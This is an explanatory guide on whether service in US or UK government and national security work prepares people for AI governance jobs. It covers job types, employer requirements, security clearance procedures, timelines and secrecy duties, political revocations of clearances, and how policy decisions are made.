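# Government and national security service as preparation for work in AI governance

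## The posts, the later jobs and what employers ask for

AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of shaping them. Officials do part of that work, and researchers at think tanks, campaigners at advocacy groups and policy staff at AI companies do much of the rest. An AI company here is a firm that develops frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Many people who want one of these jobs outside government first consider spending some years in a government department, a legislature, an intelligence agency or the armed forces. They hope to learn how officials make decisions, meet people in the right offices, and sometimes get a security clearance, which is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information up to a stated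 level. In return they accept slow promotion and limits on what they may say in public, some of which still apply after they leave.

Most of the evidence on this choice comes from the United States, where the leading AI companies are also based. In *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people who want careers with a large social effect, judges the federal government likely to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and key parts of the chip supply chain fall under its jurisdiction. The United Kingdom serves as a comparison.

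### Kinds of government service

A career civil servant is a government employee who is hired on merit and normally stays when the administration changes. The great majority of US federal agency staff are career civil servants, and their work varies so much between offices that an applicant can learn little from the label. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* gives the examples of designing research programmes, running experiments as a government scientist and managing multimillion-dollar defence contracts. Two offices in the Commerce Department are particularly important for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models.

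A political appointee is an official chosen by the president or a minister, and normally leaves when that person does. Appointees set direction, while civil servants mostly carry policy out, and an appointee almost always needs a tie to the party that holds the White House. 80,000 Hours estimates that appointees make up only about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 people in the Executive Office of the President, the group of White House offices that oversees the rest of the executive branch. The other nine-tenths are career staff, who must also advance the administration's policies even if they disagree with them.

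Congressional staff work either for one member or for a committee. A member's personal staff handle everything that reaches the office, from constituents' problems to policy in several areas, while committee staff specialise in their committee's subject and draft more of the laws. Nearly all these jobs are partisan, and many require only a bachelor's degree.

An intelligence officer collects or analyses information, most of it secret, for an agency such as the Central Intelligence Agency or the National Security Agency. Intelligence work on AI includes cybersecurity, the balance of AI power between states and dangerous uses of AI. A military officer holds a commission in one of the armed services, commands people or runs programmes, and must serve for a set number of years. The Defense Department tries out AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and battlefield decisions, so some officers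 buy, test or use these systems as part of their regular duties.

Outside programmes such as Horizon and TechCongress place fellows in congressional offices or agencies, commonly for a year or two. Fellows avoid many of the usual hiring hurdles. This helps a good deal in federal agencies, where applicants often wait months for a reply and can be rejected for breaking a formatting rule.

### Kinds of later job

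A think tank is a research organisation that tries to inform policy. Its researchers spend much of the week on one or two long projects. They read, interview people who know the technology or the law, and write drafts, which they then condense into recommendations that a busy official can use. Between drafts they brief congressional staff and answer journalists' questions. Think tanks have no formal powers, so their influence depends on whether somebody in Congress or the White House trusts them. One of them, the Foundation for American Innovation, started an AI programme in April 2023 and renamed it Super Intelligence Policy in November 2026. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond attributes the change to the speed of progress, and he regards AI that automates its own research as an urgent matter of national readiness.

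AI companies have two kinds of policy work, which job titles tend not to distinguish. One kind governs how customers may use the company's models. For example, the holder of the Washington-based national security post on OpenAI's *Product Policy* team reviews proposed high-risk uses, writes decision briefs for colleagues, helps design assessments of whether a model is fit for a given security purpose, and works with investigators on unauthorised or hostile uses. The post pays $280,000 plus equity.

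Other company staff deal mainly with governments. OpenAI's *National Security Associate, Global Affairs* might spend a day talking to US officials, speaking for the company at an event, planning its approach to a pressing policy issue, or preparing its leaders for a public appearance. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead*, a more senior post, combines both forms of work. According to a copy of the advertisement, the lead would design and argue for policy proposals, turn the company's threat research into material that officials can use, support model testing with national security partners, and shape Anthropic's own rules on the security risks of its products.

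Advocates campaign for particular measures. An advocate might spend a week meeting legislators' aides, recruiting other organisations to sign a joint letter, and finding a witness for a hearing. 80,000 Hours lists networking, coalition-building and persuasion as the skills valued in these jobs, while associating think tanks with long research projects.

People move between government and think tanks in both directions. RAND, a research organisation that does contract work for federal agencies, employs people before, between and after spells in government. 80,000 Hours points out that junior think tank jobs can be good preparation for Congress or the executive branch, so government service is only one way into AI governance.

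### Career capital

Career capital is the skills, knowledge, contacts, credentials and reputation from one job that make a person more effective in later ones. 80,000 Hours suggests that people considering a post ask whom they would meet, what they would learn, which skills they would practise, and how strong a credential the post would be. Talking to people who have worked in or near the office gives better answers than reading about it.

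Four gains from government service bear most directly on later work in AI governance. A security clearance allows a person to do classified work, provided that an organisation sponsors it for a post that needs it. Process knowledge is knowing how a proposal becomes a decision: which offices must agree, who can block it, and when in the year it could still be adopted. Contacts are the people inside government who will take a call and answer candidly. Credibility means that officials, employers and the public take a person's judgement seriously because of where that person has worked. Which of these a person gains depends on the post. A congressional aide may make many contacts without ever holding a clearance, for example, and an analyst in a secret programme may know few people outside it.

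80,000 Hours recommends that people starting in policy look for career capital first and not insist on AI-related posts. Its example is a congressional intern, who will spend much of the day answering phones and will not specialise in AI risk, but may gain tacit knowledge, a network and a credential that advance a career faster than an AI job that lacks them. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* also says that most entry-level policy jobs do not focus on AI but still make higher-impact positions easier to reach. It suggests looking for posts that offer tangible outputs such as policy memos, a close view of policymaking, and practice with tools that AI policy also uses, such as export controls or research funding.

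80,000 Hours adds two qualifications that weaken this advice considerably. If the most important decisions on AI will fall within the next three to five years, it suggests moving to AI-focused work earlier, and choosing a short master's degree over a law degree or doctorate, a fellowship that gets a person into policy work quickly, or a congressional job with faster advancement. It also advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. Career capital takes years to build and is useful only if there are years left to use it. The general advice therefore applies almost in full to a reader who expects decades of AI policy, but less to one who expects the decisive period soon.

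All of this comes from advisers' judgement rather than from a study that followed people through their careers. The advisers call their list of the most important institutions a best guess, and their stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. There is a clear reason for the advice to stay flexible, though, because an early job for one party, or even a donation to a candidate, can rule someone out of posts in the other party's offices for years.

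A government job's value as preparation is separate from the good a person does while holding it. If a CAISI tester finds that a model helps with cyberattacks and the developer fixes the fault, the public gains even if the tester's career goes no further. The job's value as preparation is the difference it makes to what the tester achieves afterwards, compared with spending the same years elsewhere. The two can differ widely. An intern answering phones does little direct good but may learn a great deal, while a specialist brought in at mid-career may do useful work every week and learn little that helps in a later post.

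Arguments for government service often fail to separate the value of the work itself from its value as preparation for later jobs. 80,000 Hours argues in a guide that carrying policies out well is often harder than thinking of them, and that even fairly junior people can make a large difference because decision-makers defer to experts. If that is right, it is a reason to join government and stay there, but not a reason for a short stay on the way to a company, since the person who leaves gives up that influence. The case for leaving has to rest on what the person will do better outside. Service can also do damage, and 80,000 Hours warns in the same guide that a harmful government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report.

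### What employers ask for

Job advertisements show roughly how much employers value government service. Besides the posts already described, OpenAI has sought a senior technical adviser for its national security policy team, and its *National Security Lead, State and Local Government, Global Affairs* deals with state and city officials. The requirements below come from copies of the advertisements on job sites. For the state and local post, the source is an automated summary, which is less reliable. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

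| Post | Experience | Government service | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, National Security Policy Lead (March 2026) | 10 or more years in national security roles | Counts, but so does private-sector national security work | Required: TS/SCI, active now or within the last two years |
| OpenAI, Product Policy, National Security | 4 or more years in national security, defence, intelligence or a similar field | No separate requirement | Eligibility is an advantage |
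| OpenAI, senior technical adviser, national security policy | 5 or more years in frontier AI policy, AI safety or a related field | No requirement; national security experience is a plus | Unmentioned |
| OpenAI, National Security Associate (September 2025) | — | Preferred ("highly desirable") | — |
| OpenAI, National Security Lead, State and Local Government | 10 or more years | Homeland security posts, federal or senior state and city, are among the essentials | — |

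TS/SCI is a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the level that most intelligence work needs. Anthropic's requirement for this clearance excludes more applicants than its requirement for ten years of experience. Someone who had spent a decade on security questions in a private firm would meet the experience requirement, but getting a clearance takes a sponsor and a post that calls for one. In practice, the applicant must have worked recently in government or for one of its contractors. A young official who had spent three or four years in an agency would have the clearance but fall well short of the required experience.

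That same official could also qualify for OpenAI's product policy post. A first spell of service could plausibly last four years, and the company treats eligibility for a US clearance, or its equivalent in another NATO country, as an advantage, not a requirement. In official usage, eligibility is a formal finding that a person can be trusted. An employer may use the word more loosely, for instance to mean that the applicant has the right citizenship and no obvious bar, so a candidate would do well to ask which meaning applies.

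The adviser's post is the most instructive because national security experience is secondary even though the post is in OpenAI's national security policy team. The core requirement is established trust within the AI safety, research and governance communities. Applicants must be able to reason about model evaluations, threat models and the limits of the evidence, but they don't need to be technical researchers. Someone with five years at an AI think tank fits this description better than someone with fifteen years at the Pentagon and none in AI.

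These employers ask for years of experience in a subject, either security or AI, much more than for years in government. A decade spent administering farm subsidies would teach someone a good deal about how policy is made but would meet none of the four experience requirements in the table. The associate job, which consists largely of dealing with officials, is the only one that explicitly counts general government experience. For someone who wants a company job later, the field of a government post therefore matters at least as much as having served.

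The sample also leans towards service because all five posts have national security in their title or their team's name. The many AI governance jobs in standards, economics or consumer protection may have quite different requirements. Both employers are AI companies. For think tanks and advocacy groups, the evidence is general guidance, which suggests that a government record helps but is not required. 80,000 Hours finds that technical expertise matters more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional roles, and adds that many think tanks are open to non-citizens, whom most federal jobs exclude.

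Advertisements have deeper limits as evidence. They describe the applicant an employer hopes for, and managers often hire someone who lacks one or two of the listed qualifications. They don't show who got the job, or whether former officials then did it better than other people. An employer that asks for ten years of government work may have learned that such people perform well, or may just want a quick way to shorten the list of applicants. Companies also fill some positions without advertising. The first members of Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council include Roy Blunt, a former senator who sat on the intelligence committee, and David S. Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Such appointments show that the company values high rank in government, but they offer little guidance to someone deciding whether to spend three years as an analyst.

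### Federal AI offices at the end of 2026

The Trump administration cut the federal workforce in 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and a hiring freeze. CAISI, the office closest to AI safety, is small and unsettled. The Commerce Department has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In *Scoop*, Axios's report on the resignation, a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the post was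 still vacant, and the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was filling in.

CAISI has lost part of its public role. In July the White House left it out of a new cybersecurity initiative, although the Commerce Department took part (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). In August Representative Ro Khanna complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing its model assessments, and asked what justified the block. By November, according to the Associated Press, the center had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White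 House office. Critics fear that this arrangement will lead officials to soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect it to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* (MeriTalk) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte wants a law making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. Such a law would give its staff some protection from the next reorganisation.

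Authority has moved towards the White House. In October President Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it began work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents. The choice of leaders suggests that a background in intelligence or defence will count for more in federal AI work than it did when the Commerce Department had the central role.

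The signs on federal hiring are mixed. CAISI has lost staff, and OpenAI has publicly urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that even a company whose models it tests considers it too weak. Attention from the president could bring new posts or leave the work to a few senior officials. Applicants would benefit from asking each office about its budget, its vacancies and who will be in charge in six months.

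Demand in the companies is easier to see. In August, Anthropic advertised a Washington post, *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026), and it has also sought a lead for its policy work on cybersecurity. OpenAI says it is hiring a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* in response to recent government actions. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House met on 3 December 2026 and agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of that month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. People who have seen government oversight from the inside are obvious candidates for the internal teams.

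## How security clearances are gained, used and lost

Written rules determine who can get a clearance and how long it lasts, so an applicant can plan around it more precisely than around contacts or reputation. A clearance is also the only thing a person gains from government service that the government can take back.

US clearances have three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a class of intelligence material that requires separate approval to access, not a fourth level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, is responsible for 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

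### From job offer to clearance

An applicant for a security clearance must be a US citizen, and a government agency must sponsor them for a post that requires classified access. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley et al., 2026), a guide that RAND researchers wrote for the US government, divides the process into six steps, starting with a conditional job offer with sponsorship.

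Private employers face further limits. A contractor may request eligibility only for its own employees or consultants, and may not build a reserve of cleared staff for work it hopes to win. The company also needs a facility clearance, a finding that the organisation can handle classified information. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a company cannot nominate itself for one. A government customer or a cleared contractor must show that the company needs classified information for a specific contract. An AI company or think tank with no classified work therefore cannot get its researchers cleared.

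The second step is a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, on the applicant's jobs, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and arrests. Applicants must answer every question, including those that seem irrelevant to the job, and the government expects the answers to be in their own words, not an AI system's. Leaving out a fact can hurt an applicant's chances more than the fact itself, because honesty is one of the main things the government checks.

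An initial screening comes next, after which an agency may let the person start work before the full investigation is finished. The equivalent for contractors' staff is temporary eligibility, once called an interim clearance. The government grants it, normally for a year at most, only if it has found no adverse information, and the holder cannot appeal if it is withdrawn. Jones adds in *DCSA Processing Times*, an article for a job board for cleared workers, that the authority controlling SCI decides separately whether to grant temporary access to it. A future intelligence analyst may therefore be unable to start early.

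In the fourth step, investigators check the answers against records, often interview the applicant, and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives. Applicants cannot pass or fail their interview, because the investigator only gathers information for someone else to judge. Most agencies do not use a polygraph, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies do. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former CIA official describes the CIA's process as uniquely intimidating and exhausting, and warns students to expect it.

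An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency then decides, under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The directive has 13 guidelines:

- loyalty to the United States
- foreign influence
- preference for another country
- sexual behaviour
- honesty and general conduct
- debts and other money problems
- drinking
- illegal drugs and misuse of other substances
- mental health, where it affects judgement or reliability
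- crime
- care with protected information
- outside activities
- use of computer systems

Each guideline describes a concern, the facts that may raise it and the facts that may reduce it. Under the foreign influence guideline, for instance, an adjudicator might worry that a foreign government could use an applicant's property abroad to pressure them, and then consider how large the applicant's interest is and which country is involved. Very few facts disqualify anyone automatically. The adjudicator weighs the person's whole history, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the person has changed. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must put national security ahead of the applicant's interest in the job.

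The guideline on outside activities is directly relevant to AI policy because it treats work for any organisation that analyses or publishes on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology as a possible concern, and that includes many think tanks. Such work doesn't rule out a clearance, but a clearance holder who wants to write for a think tank in the evenings needs to report it first.

The last step is continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial records replace the reinvestigations that were done every few years. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. A new debt or arrest can now trigger an alert at any time. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, contractors have complained that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, and that nobody can say when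 the government will resolve it.

A favourable decision makes the applicant eligible for access to classified information. To gain access, the applicant must also hold a sponsored post that requires it, need to know the particular information, sign a nondisclosure agreement and receive a security briefing. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not entitle its holder to read everything marked Top Secret. An official who moves to an unclassified post loses access but remains eligible for a time.

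### How long the process takes

The government publishes several sets of clearance times that measure different things. The table combines figures from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across agencies, with contractor figures that DCSA gave to an industry committee. The council's moderate-risk category includes Secret clearances, and its high-risk category includes Top Secret.

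| Measure | Cases counted | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, January to March 2026 | All agencies, fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process for contractors' staff, latest 2026 figures | DCSA, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Investigation alone, April to June 2026 | DCSA, all cases | 57 days | 82 days |
| Preliminary decision, April to June 2026 | Agencies able to report | 11 days | 24 days |

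For April to June the council projects that the whole process will take 82 days for a Secret clearance and 146 for Top Secret, against targets of 40 and 75. For an applicant to an AI company, the contractor figures are a better guide, at about six and a half months for Secret and eight for Top Secret. They are higher than the government-wide averages partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases. The government-wide averages also cover many military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). In the average Top Secret case for contractors' staff, the investigation now takes 97 days and adjudication 126.

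There is some reason to distrust these figures. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that 36 of the 42 timeliness statistics it examined were wrong. The sample covered one quarter of fiscal 2024 and seven agencies chosen for the audit, and agencies have since corrected the calculation that caused the errors. The council's figures for early 2026 also match, to the day, the projections it published a quarter earlier. The trend they show is probably still right, since the comparable Top Secret average was 206 days in early 2025.

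The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people start work after a preliminary decision, before the final one. That estimate is a poor guide for someone waiting for TS/SCI, because it covers all kinds of vetting, including large numbers of low-risk posts at the Department of Agriculture, and is based on incomplete data from agencies.

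Delay also makes it harder for the government to bring in outside experts. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes seven AI-related crises that could occur within two to five years, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the use of a model to design biological agents. Most of the relevant experts work outside government. Slow hiring, clearance barriers and conflict-of-interest rules hinder existing ways of borrowing them, such as temporary exchanges under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so recruitment typically takes months when a crisis might allow days. The report proposes faster clearance procedures and a National AI Reserve Corps of experts whom the government would clear in advance. If Congress or an agency created such a corps, a clearance would be more useful to people outside government, who now have few ways to keep one.

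### Leaving, returning and changing agencies

When a cleared employee leaves, access ends at once. A security officer debriefs the person, reminds them of their duty to keep secrets, and records the end of access. *Defense Contractor Layoffs* explains that eligibility is not revoked at that point. Neither resignation nor redundancy counts as a finding against the person.

Eligibility then normally stays usable for two years. ClearanceJobs quotes a contributor who counts the period from the day a person signs the debriefing certificate. *Breaks in service*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the rule for former government employees. If someone has been away for less than two years and the old investigation is otherwise current, the agency must at least review an updated questionnaire and the relevant records. It need not reinvestigate unless the review suggests that the person may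 no longer meet the standard. U.S. Army guidance uses the same two-year limit.

Jones, in *The 24-Month Clock*, disputes that this two-year limit is still law. The current regulation for contractors gives no number of months. The test is whether the person's eligibility and investigation are still current, and Jones traces the two-year figure to a Pentagon manual that lost its authority in February 2021. Jones reads the contractor regulation fairly but leaves out the separate rule for people who have left government employment. The contractor regulation also denies the short route to anyone whose eligibility lapsed during the break, and agencies commonly treat eligibility as lapsed after two years, so a person planning a career is safer assuming the two-year limit applies.

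The period may soon become three years. Trusted Workforce 2.0, the vetting reform the government began in 2018, includes a procedure called re-establishment of trust for people who return after a break. Under the plan ClearanceJobs describes, someone away for less than 36 months would submit a new questionnaire and fingerprints, and would need no new investigation if these raised no concern. The council scheduled the necessary database change for September 2026, though several parts of the reform have run late. Kyzer, who edits ClearanceJobs' coverage, treats two years as the current rule and three as a planned change. Congress has also asked for a study of a five-year period for veterans, but that is not policy.

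Suppose investigators completed an analyst's background check in June 2023. She leaves her intelligence agency with a TS/SCI clearance on 29 January 2027 and joins a think tank, where she does no classified work.

In the first version, she applies to an AI company on 29 July 2028, after 18 months. The two-year period runs until 29 January 2029, so she still qualifies for a post like Anthropic's that accepts a TS/SCI held within the last two years. If the company has a facility clearance and a contract that requires her access, it can sponsor her. She fills in an updated questionnaire, and officials check it and her records. If they find no new problem, her Top Secret eligibility could be usable within weeks. SCI needs a separate approval, perhaps with another polygraph.

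In the second version, she applies on 29 January 2030, after exactly three years. She needs a new investigation under present practice, and the planned rule would not help her because it covers only breaks of less than 36 months. If the company sponsored her the day she applied and her case took the current contractor average of 243 days, she would have an answer on 29 September 2030. She would do better to start looking in the first half of 2028, so that an employer has time to make an offer and submit the request before the two years run out in January 2029. Before she leaves the agency, she should also ask its security officer which rule applies and how her record will show her status.

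Moving directly between cleared jobs is much easier. Under another directive, SEAD 7, the new agency should normally accept an existing clearance and decide within five business days of receiving the file. If the investigation is more than seven years old, the agency may still accept the clearance but must open a new investigation. Transfers inside the Defense Department take about two days. The figures do not yet cover moves between departments, where the new agency may ask for a polygraph or another test that the first did not require. GAO has also questioned the reliability of the data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances.

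### Which later jobs use a clearance

Three kinds of work in AI governance depend on access to classified information. The first is supplying models to agencies that handle secrets. Anthropic announced a set of Claude models for classified environments in June 2025. A company that supplies such models needs some cleared staff to support the system and discuss its uses with the customer. A policy adviser without access may know the contract's general terms but not how the agency's analysts use the model.

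Joint testing of dangerous capabilities also requires clearances. To test whether a model reveals useful information about nuclear weapons, testers must know which answers would be useful, and much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. Employees with a clearance can discuss why an answer is dangerous, but colleagues without one may learn only that the model failed.

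The third use is research that requires a clearance. RAND runs research centres for the Defense Department, and some of its projects use classified material or produce reports that are never made public. A researcher there might use intelligence that a university group could not obtain to compare American and Chinese AI programmes. Reserve military service can also keep a person's access current while they hold a civilian job.

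Most writing and advocacy on AI policy does not require a clearance. A think tank report has to rest on evidence that its readers can check, so a former analyst cannot support an argument with something she read in a classified file. Even confirming or correcting a newspaper story may disclose a secret. Having done the work can still help her choose better questions, even after her clearance lapses. Of the five company posts described earlier, only Anthropic's required an active or recent clearance.

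Pay surveys of cleared workers, such as those by ClearanceJobs, can show that people with Top Secret clearances earn more than people with Secret ones. Recruiters often say that a clearance raises pay, but these surveys don't show that it does. Cleared workers are often experienced engineers or live near Washington, where salaries are high, and the sites that publish the surveys earn money from employers who want cleared staff. Comparing people with the same job, city and experience would give better evidence. Some premium is plausible, because an employer who hires a cleared person may avoid an eight-month wait. But it would apply only to jobs that need access, so it would be worth nothing to someone headed for an advocacy group.

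### What a clearance holder gives up

Everyone with access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. The agreement covers that information but not opinions, so a former official may call an export rule foolish as long as she does not reveal classified facts to support her view.

Prepublication review, which requires some current and former officials to submit work to the government before publishing it, places a heavier burden on writers. The separate agreement for SCI requires review of writing that touches on such material, and the CIA's agreement covers intelligence subjects more widely. Someone who has held only a Secret clearance usually has a narrower duty to check with an official when unsure whether a fact is classified.

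The courts have upheld prepublication review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had not submitted it for review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Five former officials challenged the system in 2019, in the case that became *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the agencies' vague rules and slow reviews discouraged lawful speech and gave reviewers too much power over criticism. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2021, finding the restrictions reasonable, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

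For a writer on AI policy, the main drawback of review is delay. A book can wait some months, but a comment on a bill is of little use after the vote. The duty also covers drafts, so a former analyst may need approval before she shows a relevant manuscript to an editor or to colleagues without clearances. Anyone who expects to publish for a living should read the exact agreement before signing it and ask how long recent reviews have taken. For them, the difference in review requirements between an intelligence agency and a Commerce Department office may matter more than any difference in salary.

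Applicants must list foreign nationals they have close or continuing contact with, who may be relatives, friends or research partners. Once cleared, they must report new contacts of this kind and seek approval for private travel abroad. There is no list of forbidden countries, and since 2017 no government-wide rule has required dual citizens to give up a foreign passport. But AI governance is an international field, and someone with co-authors in London, Toronto and Beijing will spend longer on the forms and may wait longer for a decision. The reporting duties end when the person leaves cleared work, but the nondisclosure agreement remains in force.

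Drug rules follow federal law, so a clearance holder may not use cannabis even in a state that permits it. Past use does not necessarily disqualify an applicant who has stopped, discloses it and does not intend to resume. Some agencies require a longer period without drugs than others. Walsh and colleagues warn that living with a drug user can also raise concerns. They add that treatment for mental health problems does not count against an applicant, though coworkers may say otherwise.

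The citizenship requirement is the hardest of these barriers to overcome. Many researchers who work in the United States on visas or green cards are ineligible for the usual clearance, regardless of their expertise. They can still do most of the think tank and advocacy work described above.

### Revocation for political reasons

Presidents have wide power over clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an outside board could not re-examine the merits of a refusal. The ordinary procedure still gives most people the reasons for a decision against them and a chance to appeal. In 2025 President Trump bypassed that procedure for a number of his critics and opponents.

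On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered agencies to revoke any current clearances held by John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and by the former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In March he extended the revocations to Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and others. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced the revocation of clearances held by 37 more current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising or leaking intelligence.

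Two of the actions also affected employers. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, who had defended the security of the 2020 election as head of the government's cybersecurity agency. The same order suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked, pending a review. Krebs resigned within days. Other orders threatened clearances at law firms that had represented the president's opponents or employed people he disliked, and federal judges struck down several of these orders. In December 2025 a judge also blocked the government from revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, but left it free to act against him through the normal process.

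Presidents can also use their discretion in people's favour. In January 2025 Trump authorised interim TS/SCI access for some incoming White House staff for up to six months. The news outlet MS Now later reported that one close aide, Natalie Harp, had worked there for more than a year without completing the usual process, although she has since received a clearance.

Most people who lost clearances in 2025 were prominent or had a personal dispute with the president. They are few compared with the nearly one million contractor staff in continuous vetting, so a little-known analyst who writes a critical paper on AI testing faces a low risk. The risk is higher for people who are more prominent or whose income depends more on access. An advocate who does no classified work would mainly lose the chance to return to it quickly, while the head of a company's classified programme could lose their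 job. The order against SentinelOne also gives that person's employer a reason to discourage public criticism, even if no official has complained. Anyone who plans to criticise the government would be wise to choose later work that doesn't need a clearance, or at least to make sure they can afford to lose theirs.

### Developed Vetting in the United Kingdom

The nearest British equivalent to a Top Secret clearance is Developed Vetting, which covers people who need frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. As in the United States, people cannot apply without a sponsor. The process includes questionnaires on personal history and finances, record checks, references, and a long interview that can cover family, debts, drinking and relationships. Citizenship rules depend on the post, and applicants have usually needed about ten years' residence in the UK. British secrecy law is harsher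 than American law. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a current or former member of the intelligence services commits a crime by disclosing, without authority, any information about security or intelligence gained in that work, even if the disclosure does no harm. A former British intelligence officer who moves to an AI think tank therefore needs official permission before drawing on that work in public.

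## Learning how policy is made

People can learn how a government makes decisions without a sponsor, and no official can take that knowledge away. Much of it is in public laws and manuals, yet outsiders often lack it. Tom Kalil, who worked on science and technology in the Clinton and Obama White Houses for 16 years, describes a typical meeting in Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur* (2023). A visitor would tell him that their subject was extremely important. Kalil would agree and ask what they wanted him to do, and the visitor would reply that the government should make it a priority. Many could say no more than that. Kalil would then ask them to imagine that the president had offered to phone anyone they chose, and to say whom the president should call and what he should ask for.

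A good answer requires knowing how the process works, including which document would put the decision into effect. Kalil treats that document as the best place to start. In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, he recalls getting a line into the State of the Union address by talking to the speechwriter. Executive orders, bills, regulations and calls for grant applications also have drafters, and an outsider does best to find them before the text is settled.

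Officials also need advice in a form they can use. Todd Moss wrote papers full of statistical tables at a think tank before he became a deputy assistant secretary of state. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, he says he never saw such a table in government. He received summaries, usually of a page or less, with the minimum he needed to make a decision. He now runs a think tank, and most of his policy work is writing one- or two-page memos that are each for one particular person and never published.

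### Four procedures

US departments settle a common position through a series of meetings and written clearances called the interagency process. On security questions, the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), in the White House, normally run it. The NSC staff or a department circulates a paper with a few options, and working-level officials comment after checking with their lawyers and budget staff. The paper then goes to a committee of officials at about assistant secretary level, which settles most of the details. Disputes go up to the Deputies Committee of second-ranking department officials, and then to the Principals Committee of cabinet secretaries. If the principals disagree, or the matter is important enough, the president receives a memo with the options and each department's view. One department then writes the order or rule that carries out the decision.

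No department has a formal veto in this process, but any of them can object and send the question to a higher level, which delays the decision. On Moss's first day at the State Department, his boss warned him that "the enemy is right here in the building". She meant that other offices would do more to stop his proposals than any foreign government. He adds that officials bargain before a meeting, so anyone who arrives without knowing the others' positions has already lost. An outside proposal is therefore most useful before the departments commit to a position.

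The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the Defense Department. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach measures that would never get a separate vote. Members and their staff collect proposals in the winter and early spring. The House and Senate armed services committees write their versions in late spring or summer, and each chamber then considers amendments. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the House floor. Senate leaders usually bundle the uncontroversial amendments, and one senator's objection can keep an amendment out of the bundle. In the autumn, committee leaders negotiate a single text, which normally passes in December.

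A provision in the annual National Defense Authorization Act that falls under another committee's subject, such as export controls, usually also needs the consent of that committee's leaders. Its sponsor has to approach them in the spring, because in November they can remove it without a public vote. The Senate's version of the 2026 act included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, but negotiators left it out of the final text. The defense act can cover a wide range of policy. The 2019 act, for example, included the Export Control Reform Act, the main legal basis for today's chip controls, and created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which later recommended controls on China.

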